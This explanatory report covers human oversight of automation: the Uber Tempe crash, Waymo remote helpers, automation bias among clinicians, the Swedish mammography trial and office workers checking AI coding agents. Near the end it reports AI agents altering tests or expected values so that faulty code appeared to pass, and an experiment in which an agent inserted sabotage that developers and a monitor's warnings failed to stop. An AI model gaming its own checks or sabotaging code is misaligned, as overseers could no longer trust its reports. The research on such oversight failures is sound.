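A warning at the start of the braking delay would have given her 1.2 seconds, which is still too short for most people. The alert would have had to sound almost 4 seconds before impact for a driver with an average takeover time to stop before reaching Herzberg. At that point the software was classifying Herzberg as a vehicle in the next lane, which was no reason for an alert. A takeover request can only help if the system detects the failure early enough, which it did not do in Tempe.

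On Visual Expert, the human factors specialist Marc Green argues that laboratory studies understate the problem, because the sessions are short and participants know they are being tested. Green concludes that a person supervising a self-driving car is unlikely to avoid a collision without an early warning. This is compatible with the NTSB's finding that an attentive driver had enough time to react, because Green doubts that a person can stay attentive in such a job. An employer who relies on a supervisor needs that person to stay attentive and to have enough time to react.

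### Who took the blame

Local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to another county to avoid a conflict of interest. In a one-page letter, the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons. The letter also recommended an expert analysis of what the driver should have been able to see, because the crash video probably didn't show events accurately. In the video, Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, but NTSB investigators who visited the road at night could see much better than the video suggests. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona, according to Fortune (2019).

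Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020 (Shepardson, Reuters). On 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Under the plea agreement, the offence could become a misdemeanour if she met the conditions of her probation (ABC15).

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that people who work with an automated system but have only limited control over it can end up taking the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where early accounts blamed the operators for a failure that had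 much to do with the design of the plant.

The NTSB's findings partly fit this description. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green criticises this ranking because the NTSB itself had explained how such a job erodes attention. However, the NTSB does not assign legal blame, and it addressed all its recommendations to Uber, government bodies and an association of state vehicle authorities.

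There is a good case against treating Vasquez as a crumple zone. She had accepted a paid job with one central duty and had at least three weeks of training for it. The NTSB concluded that a lack of knowledge about the system played no part in the crash. She also had full control of the brakes. The crew at Three Mile Island misread confusing instruments while trying to save the plant, whereas Vasquez was not looking at the road. Herzberg had never agreed to take part in a test, and her main protection from the software's mistakes was the safety driver. If safety drivers faced no consequences for ignoring the road, the public would have even less reason to accept such tests.

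These arguments justify holding Vasquez responsible, but they don't explain why only she was held responsible. Uber chose the braking delay, switched off Volvo's system, removed the second operator and rarely checked the recordings. Punishing an operator also doesn't make the next car safer. Uber's changes after the crash did more for safety. It removed the delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second person back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and alerted a line manager. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg without the operator's help.

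### Robotaxis in 2026: answering questions instead of watching

According to *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026), companies were offering paid rides without a safety driver in more than 20 cities by March 2026. Some firms still had people on board. Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and Motional, another robotaxi developer, typically still had someone in the car in early 2026.

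Waymo, the largest American operator, relies on remote staff. In February 2026 it had about 70 of them on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per person (Waymo, *Advice, not control*, 2026). The ratio may have changed since then, because Waymo had expanded to 13 metropolitan areas by September (Herger, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, 2026).

Waymo's remote staff answer queries from its cars rather than watching them, because nobody could watch 43 cars at once. When a car encounters something ambiguous, it sends a query, such as whether a lane is closed, and the next available person answers, usually within seconds. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime and can reject the advice. This avoids the vigilance problem, because nobody has to stare at a road where nothing happens. But remote staff can't catch a mistake the car doesn't detect, and Uber's software would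 not have sent a query about Herzberg in time.

The car must therefore prevent collisions itself. The NTSB found that when a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, the remote agent became involved only after the impact, by calling the emergency services. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. If a car is that safe, removing its human supervisor may reduce safety only slightly.

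Remote staff can also introduce errors. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car's software prompted a remote agent in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles passed the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). As at Three Mile Island, the automation responded correctly until a person intervened.

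The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent made the mistake. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, questions whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither explanation seems very likely. Waymo's staff without US licences are in the Philippines, and the car was standing still, so a delay of a fraction of a second should not have mattered much. A more plausible explanation is that someone who joins a scene halfway through and answers within seconds will sometimes misread it.

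Staff workload is harder to judge. Waymo's cars give about 400,000 rides a week, or roughly 34 an hour for each agent on duty. If every ride produced one question that took 30 seconds to answer, an agent would be busy for 17 minutes of each hour. With four such questions per ride, the agent would have 68 minutes of work each hour. Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote staff step in, and all refused to say. Markey then asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

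The companies were more open about working hours. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) writes that remote staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, work 12-hour day or night shifts with breaks. Markey's office published this reply together with those from other firms. May Mobility gives its remote staff a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch. Tesla's remote staff typically do seven and a half hours of active work, with two 15-minute breaks and lunch. As a last resort, they may drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Motional judges its staff partly by how quickly they resolve a request, which could encourage hasty answers. None of these replies includes error rates by hour of the shift, so outsiders can't tell whether a truck gets worse advice in an agent's twelfth hour than in the first.

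## Clinicians checking AI diagnoses: misplaced agreement and lost skill

A radiologist checking an AI system's reading of a scan has advantages that a safety driver lacks. The image stays still, the decision can usually wait a few minutes, and the radiologist has spent years learning to do the task without a machine. These conditions favor human supervision, and it sometimes works, but clinicians also agree with wrong outputs they would have rejected on their own, and they may get worse at the task once an AI system does part of it.

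### Acting on a wrong output, and missing what the system did not flag

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Some patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners as a result. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a programmer misses a defect after an AI reviewer reports none.

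*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) reports the best-known experiment on errors of commission in radiology. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade how suspicious 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) looked. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

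| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) cautions that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. Correct suggestions also helped the radiologists, which explains some of the gap. So the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

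People may defer to any confident adviser, human or machine. Sánchez describes an earlier experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

Errors of omission are harder to study because researchers need cases that the AI missed. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms, and the AI missed a cancer in 14 of them, according to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. The readers found a median of 71 percent of those 14 cancers without the AI and 39 percent with it, or about 10 cancers compared with 5 or 6. They worked unaided in the first round, so practice should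 have improved their performance in the second, when they had the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but a drop this large among experienced readers is worrying.

### The knee-scan experiment

AI can make clinicians much more accurate overall even when it also causes automation bias. In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues had 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals check 200 knee MRI scans for a torn anterior cruciate ligament. Each clinician read all the scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI system's diagnosis and confidence level and once without, in random order. Average accuracy was 87.2 percent without the AI and 96.4 percent with it.

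The clinicians made 290 errors when using the AI. In 132 of these (45.5 percent), the clinician agreed with the AI's wrong diagnosis of a scan they had diagnosed correctly without it. The researchers attributed these errors to automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites the result as an example of what can go wrong under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which expects overseers to remain alert to automation bias.

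The 45.5 percent is a share of a small total. Without the AI, the same clinicians made about 1,020 errors. Some of the 132 errors were probably ordinary changes of mind, because people who read a difficult scan twice don't always give the same answer. In about 64 readings, a clinician who had misdiagnosed the scan without the AI got it right with the AI, even though the AI was wrong. If random changes of mind are equally common in both directions, the net number of errors the AI caused on these scans was closer to 70 than to 132.

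Clinicians without training in sports medicine made an average of 4.5 of these errors each, while the specialists made 1.6. But the non-specialists also gained the most from the AI, and their accuracy rose from 79.0 to 95.5 percent. When the researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, all denied that the AI had misled them.

Before the test, the researchers had shown the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and told them not to rely on the AI when its confidence was low, but that was still when they were misled most often. Longer training may not be enough either. Sánchez reports a trial by Qazi and others with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who received a language model's suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The training didn't fully protect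 the physicians, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it doesn't show that the training was useless.

### When checking adds more errors than it removes

A supervisor can also make the opposite mistake of overriding a correct output. Psychologists analyse both mistakes using signal detection theory. Here, the "signal" is a wrong output, and the supervisor's performance depends on the share of wrong outputs they catch and the share of correct outputs they override.

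Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 diagnoses, of which 20 are wrong. A clinician checking them corrects 60 percent of the wrong ones and mistakenly overrides 5 percent of the right ones. The clinician fixes 12 errors and misses 8, but also introduces 49 new ones (5 percent of 980). The hospital ends up with 57 errors, compared with 20 if no one had checked.

In general, checking reduces the number of errors only if

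*h* × *p* > *f* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* is the share of those that the checker catches, and *f* is the share of right outputs that the checker overrides. Right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1 in this example, so *f* matters much more than *h*. The table shows what different changes would achieve.

| Change | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Errors remaining |
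|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 49 | 57 |
| The checker catches all 20 errors | 20 | 49 | 49 |
| The checker overrides only 0.5 percent of right outputs | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| A second person, who is right nine times in ten, decides the 61 disputed outputs | 11 | 5 | 14 |
| The checker reviews only the riskiest 100 outputs, which contain 15 of the errors | 9 | 4 | 15 |

Even a checker who catches every error makes things worse if they override 5 percent of the correct outputs. A checker who catches 60 percent of errors helps only if they override less than about 1.2 percent of the correct outputs.

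Having the checker override less often helps only a little, because a more reluctant checker also lets more real errors through. Signal detection theory separates the checker's threshold, which is how suspicious they must be before they override, from their ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. This ability, written *d′*, is the difference between their average suspicion of wrong outputs and of right ones, measured in standard deviations. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both cases, the checker in the example has a *d′* of 1.9. With the best possible threshold, this checker would override about 4 outputs in 1,000 and leave just under 19 errors, barely better than no checking. A checker with a *d′* of 3 could reduce the errors to about 11. To improve *d′*, the employer has to give the checker more information, such as an earlier scan or a second test, or more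 time.

The same checker can also go from useful to harmful as the AI improves. At the rates in the example, checking reduces errors only when more than 7.7 percent of outputs are wrong. If 200 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the checker would fix 120 and introduce 40, leaving 120 errors in total.

The knee-scan experiment allows the same calculation with real clinicians. The AI was wrong in about 9 percent of readings. Clinicians gave the right diagnosis in 67 percent of those, and a wrong one in 0.7 percent of the readings where the AI was right. The final error rate was 3.6 percent, lower than for either the AI or the clinicians alone. Gaube and colleagues treat outperforming both as the most demanding form of effective oversight. If clinicians kept correcting and introducing errors at the same rates, checking would no longer reduce errors once the AI was wrong in less than about 1 percent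 of readings. Clinicians would probably catch a smaller share of its errors before then, because people are worse at detecting rare failures.

Errors are not all equally bad, so counting them is not enough to judge whether checking is worthwhile. In cancer screening, a wrong override often means that a healthy woman has to return for more tests, while catching an AI error can lead to an earlier diagnosis. In the example, checking is worthwhile if the benefit of preventing one AI error outweighs the harm of about four errors that the checker introduces. A hospital should make this judgement openly before deciding how readily its staff should override the system.

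Clinicians also face legal risk. Sánchez points out that they may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. The body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. This legal risk seems a plausible source of strain, since clinicians answer for the outcome but often can't tell which recommendations to trust.

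Clinicians need to know roughly how often a system is wrong to set a sensible threshold for trusting it, and they may not be able to tell from individual cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays later found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses saw one alert at a time, so they could hardly have worked out these rates at the bedside.

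### Do explanations help?

Explanations are supposed to increase *d′* by showing the checker why the system reached its conclusion. For medical images, a common kind is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the output.

The experimental results are mixed. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six radiologists at one centre read 200 mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI plus saliency maps. In cases the researchers designed so that the AI's output was wrong, automation bias occurred 36.1 percent of the time without the maps and about 17 percent with them. The least experienced radiologists were the most susceptible.

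An earlier and better-known experiment by Jabbour and others, published in JAMA in 2023, had less encouraging results. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, and by about 9 when explanations accompanied them. In MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, Suman Pal, a hospital physician who was not involved in the study, noted that the explanations had not significantly reduced the harm. When the AI was unbiased, predictions with explanations raised accuracy by more than 4 points. Explanations therefore seem to do little harm when the AI is right, but a hospital can't count on them to offset its errors.

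A convincing explanation can increase clinicians' agreement with a wrong answer. Most such explanations are approximations that a separate method computes after the prediction. Sánchez notes that they don't reproduce the model's internal calculation, that small changes to the image can alter them, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. A map that highlights a shadow on the lung shows which area influenced the model's output, but not whether the shadow is pneumonia. If right and wrong outputs come with equally plausible explanations, the explanations make clinicians more willing to agree but no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

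In the worked example, this would leave *d′* at 1.9 but raise the threshold. Suppose the explanations cut wrong overrides from 5 to 1 percent. The checker's catch rate would then fall from 60 to about 33 percent, so the checker would miss 13 of the AI's 20 errors instead of 8. Total errors would still fall from 57 to 23, because there would be far fewer wrong overrides. A hospital that counted only total errors would conclude that the explanations had made checking more accurate, even though there would be only 20 errors with no checker at all.

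How easily the clinician can check the output itself may matter more. A box around a suspicious spot on a mammogram directs the radiologist to a place they can inspect in seconds. A diagnosis in fluent prose can take almost as much work to check as to produce. Sánchez suggests that this could explain why physicians gained so little from GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, in a 2024 trial by Goh and others. Fifty physicians worked through difficult cases. Those with access to the model scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, while the model alone scored 92 percent. The trial didn't measure the reason for the small gain, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

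Another approach is to withhold the outputs that are most likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues estimated that if the AI had given no diagnosis for the 16 riskiest knee scans, errors from automation bias would have fallen from 132 to 77. Total errors would have fallen only from 290 to 265, because clinicians often get those scans wrong on their own. This simulation used the same clinicians' earlier answers, so the real benefit could be smaller. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) explore a version in which a second model decides which predictions to withhold. They worry, among other things, that clinicians may rely too heavily on predictions that are less accurate for some groups of patients.

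### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

All these remedies depend on the clinician still being able to do the task without the AI. A 2025 study by Budzyń and others raised doubts about this. It covered four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. During a colonoscopy, the doctor guides a camera through the bowel, and the system marks suspicious areas on the screen.

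The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. All 19 doctors were experienced.

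The study's main weakness is that it compared two periods without a group of similar centres that never introduced the AI. As Sánchez points out, the patients may have changed, or the season may have made a difference. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to acquire. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen, in which case they might recover after a few days without the AI. Sánchez found no other study that measured this kind of loss directly. A more convincing test would introduce the system at centres in random order and follow them for a year or more.

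Clinics also have to weigh the possible loss of skill against what the AI adds. In one randomised trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas in 54.8 percent of patients with AI support and 40.4 percent without it. In another, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1 and 20.3 percent. If the AI raises detection by about 9 points when it is on, and introducing it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off, a clinic will find adenomas in more patients overall as long as it uses the AI in more than about 40 percent of examinations. Most clinics that buy the system would probably use it more than that.

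That calculation leaves out the supervisor's job of noticing when the system fails. A doctor who searches less carefully is less likely to find the adenoma that the AI missed, as with the British mammogram readers. This is Bainbridge's old warning that skills fade without use. Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly measure how well their staff perform without AI. Nobody has yet worked out how often, but such testing seems sensible for any employer who relies on staff to catch the system's mistakes.

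### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence that clinicians and AI can work well together comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The work is repetitive, with hundreds of images a week and very few cancers, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support.

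*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results, which cover interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last round.

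| | With AI support | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | about 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5 percent | 73.8 percent |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom readers correctly cleared) | 98.5 percent | 98.5 percent |
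| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with AI support found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings, and the false positive rate hardly changed. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, are the best test for errors of omission because they may include cancers that both the AI and the radiologist overlooked. The interval cancer rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ranges from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial's goal was to show that the rate was at most 20 percent higher with AI, so it met that goal without proving an improvement.

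Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the rest might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Most of the additional cancers were small but invasive, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, the type most likely to be harmless. This is reassuring, but the trial has not measured deaths from breast cancer or how many women received treatment they didn't need.

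Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the arrangement in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, with results from the first 80,033 women. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots, but these marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had read the image without them and switched them on. Radiologists could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues, and radiologists always decided whether to recall a woman.

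This arrangement resembles the changes that helped in the worked example. It concentrated attention where cancers were likely. One in 14 women with a score of 10 had a cancer that the radiologists found, compared with about one in 200 in the group without AI. The radiologists also had to form a view of the image before they saw the marks, but they saw the risk score from the start because the researchers wanted it to influence them. The researchers expected a high score to make radiologists search harder and a low one to make them less likely to recall healthy women.

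The radiologists used their own judgment when reviewing the AI's results. They were told to recall every woman in the top 1 percent of risk, except for obvious false positives. The AI put 490 women in this group, and the radiologists recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read scans alone. The researchers also checked during the trial that the recall rate didn't fall, and could have stopped the trial if too few cancers were found.

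The trial tested all these features together, so it can't show which ones were essential. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the researchers also acknowledge that the trial was limited to one country, one type of mammography machine, one AI system and experienced readers. In AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Lång says the team is now running the AI on the control group's mammograms to learn how it changes radiologists' decisions.

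MASAI's results are compatible with those of the British eye-tracking study, because the effect of automation bias depends on how often the AI misses something. Suppose a reader finds 71 of 100 cancers unaided. If the AI flags 90 of the 100 and the reader accepts nine out of ten of those flags, the reader finds 81. If the reader then finds only 39 percent of the ten that the AI missed, the total is about 85. Automation bias makes the reader miss about three cancers, but the reader still finds 14 more than without the AI. This benefit could shrink if the AI's performance declined and nobody noticed, so Lång and colleagues want any screening programme that adopts such a system to monitor it continuously. They also warn that evidence of safety could lead radiologists to rely on the AI too much over time.

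This seems most likely with low-risk mammograms. In the first 80,033 women, radiologists read 30,464 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers, or about one in 5,000. Most of the trial's radiologists read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, so someone who read only this group might find one cancer a year. Staying alert is hard when cancers are that rare, and the AI's low score gives the reader little reason to expect one. If the AI cleared these women by itself, radiologists would have about two-thirds fewer readings but could miss up to six of the 244 cancers found in that part of the trial. Lång and colleagues kept a radiologist in charge of every decision, partly because the law on AI that reads mammograms alone is still unsettled.

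## Office workers supervising AI agents: missed errors and mental fatigue

AI agents, which are usually built around a language model, let office workers hand over whole tasks. A clerk can have an agent reconcile a month's invoices, and a programmer can have one add a feature to a website. Each can come back later to a finished result. The worker writes the instructions, answers the agent's questions and decides whether to accept the work. Office workers often have to judge a large piece of work without having seen it done, whereas a radiologist looks at the same scan as the AI system.

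Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who adopted agents early. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 answered both times. Most reported spending less time writing code, and their work shifted modestly towards checking. They consistently felt more productive, but said their concentration and mental effort had got worse. These are the engineers' own perceptions, and the tools were less capable than today's agents.

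Agents also produce work faster than people can read it. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, a person needs at least three and a half minutes to read one minute of an agent's output.

### When an office agent counts as high-risk

Under the EU AI Act, whether an AI agent is high-risk depends on what it is for and hardly at all on how much it does alone. An agent that ranks job applicants or evaluates employees' performance generally falls under the high-risk rules for managing workers. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people. An agent that drafts letters, reconciles invoices or writes ordinary business software is usually not high-risk.

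The high-risk classification does not always match the danger. A coding agent that helps write a warehouse truck's control software is probably not high-risk itself, because the safety function belongs to the truck, not the tool that helped write its code. But a mistake that a tired programmer approves could still injure someone. The strain on that programmer is the same whether or not the agent is classified as high-risk, and general OSH law requires the employer to assess it in both cases.

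### People who check and still miss the defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Several described approving an agent's work after checking only that it ran, and some did not notice that they had stopped checking until something went wrong. The researchers then had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use a coding agent for six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it had a defect that automatic checks did not catch. In the remaining two, the checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem.

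The code had to pass the automatic checks before participants could hand it over, and the researchers told them that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39 percent. Their average confidence that the finished code met every requirement was 4.13 out of 5. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Dissanayake and colleagues give no matching figures for the other two conditions, but report that participants readily identified faulty code when the checks failed.

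Almost everyone did some checking of their own, so laziness explains little of this. The outcomes break down as follows:

| What happened | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| They checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| They tested a specific requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
| They produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
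| They recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| They found it with a targeted check and fixed it | 26 |
| They fixed it in another way, such as by editing the code directly | 2 |

One task shows why a general check fails. The agent had to add up a gym member's charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled payments, but its code ignored the refunds too. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled payment would not necessarily reveal this error. To find it, a participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the total was not zero. In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant did not test any specific requirement.

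Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. This doesn't prove that more time would have helped, because fixing a defect also takes time. Programming skill seems to matter more than familiarity with agents. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, while people who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did.

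The 39 percent is not an estimate for offices, because it depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants caught the refund error in 9 of 12 cases, but only 1 of 12 noticed that the code merged two classes when one started exactly as the other ended. One participant said the tasks felt too unimportant for much effort. On the other hand, a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, and rarer defects would probably be harder to catch.

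Asking an agent to test its own work may not reveal its errors. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines 249 trials in which agents submitted faulty code for engineering calculations. In 71 trials, the agent's check contained the same error or untested assumption as the code, so the two agreed. In 30, the agent changed the test or reinterpreted its result to explain away a discrepancy. One model replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its wrong answer. A worker who saw only "all tests passed" could not tell that the code was faulty.

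Warnings don't reliably fix the problem either. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94 percent missed sabotage that an agent had inserted into the code. Even when a monitoring system explicitly warned them, 56 percent accepted the malicious code.

### How experienced developers cope

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 mostly experienced developers described how they supervise AI agents. They did much of the work before the agent started, by restricting what it could do, agreeing a plan with it and splitting the job into pieces small enough to check. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. They talked most about reviewing the finished code, partly because they found it hard to understand code they hadn't written and felt they had to review everything again each time the agent corrected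 something.

To keep up, the workers used shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects, where they were least able to spot a mistake. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

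Another developer, by contrast, read and approved every line because colleagues' decisions depended on knowing exactly what the code did. Several people checked more or less closely depending on the task, and let agents "run wild" only on prototypes.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, which sells coding agents and also employs the researchers. Participants mostly delegated small tasks. The interviews show which shortcuts people use, but not how often those shortcuts let an error through. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports a similar preference among scientists for running code over reading it. 53 percent of their accounts of checking AI-written code mention running it, and 19 percent mention reading it.

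### "Brain fry" and other reports of strain

In March 2026, the consultancy Boston Consulting Group called this kind of tiredness "brain fry". *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, a Harvard Business Review article by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, drew on a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14 percent of those who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. Respondents described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, slower decisions and headaches.

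In the survey reported in *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight put in 14 percent more mental effort and reported 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload. Among people with brain fry, 34 percent intended to leave their employer, compared with 25 percent of the others. Karasek's demand-control model would predict this pattern where workers have little say over the pace of work.

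Workers who used AI to take over routine, repetitive tasks reported less burnout, but not less mental fatigue. BCG's summary of *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* also mentions avoiding emotional exhaustion. Axios writes that replacing routine tasks can reduce brain fry itself, but burnout is chronic and brain fry is a more immediate kind of fatigue, so reducing one may not reduce the other. Someone whose agent handles the dull part of their job could still be exhausted by checking the agent's work.

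The survey is weak evidence that oversight causes the fatigue. Like most of the primary studies in the NIOSH review, it covers a single point in time, so overloaded jobs may explain both the oversight and the fatigue. The survey question also defines brain fry as fatigue caused by AI, so tired respondents had to judge whether AI was the reason. Because it asks whether they have ever had the experience, the 14 percent could include many people who had it only once. BCG advises companies on adopting AI, so it benefits commercially from finding a problem that better management can solve.

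Independent research suggests something similar. Vella and Blincoe, of the University of Auckland, followed the same engineers for six months. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying a US technology company with about 200 employees. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that staff there took on more tasks, worked faster and worked longer hours after adopting AI, although the company had not required them to use it. Some began prompting AI during lunch and breaks, and found that time less refreshing.

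Long and colleagues' interviews with 14 developers suggest how supervising agents can become tiring. The developers typically started a second or third agent because they were waiting for the first. Waiting for a program to finish used to be a short rest, but one developer with five or six agents reported almost always answering questions or redirecting something. Another said that following several features at once left the brain "fried quickly".

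In an experiment reported in *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 60 people do three Python tasks with different kinds of AI assistance and without any. The assistants lowered workload and made people faster and more accurate. But stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and the amount of checking and repair statistically explained part of the rise. Dissanayake and colleagues, by contrast, found no reliable differences in heart or breathing measurements between tasks with correct, silently defective and visibly failing code. A single laboratory session can't show how months of this work affect someone's health.

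### Two hours of checking in every hour

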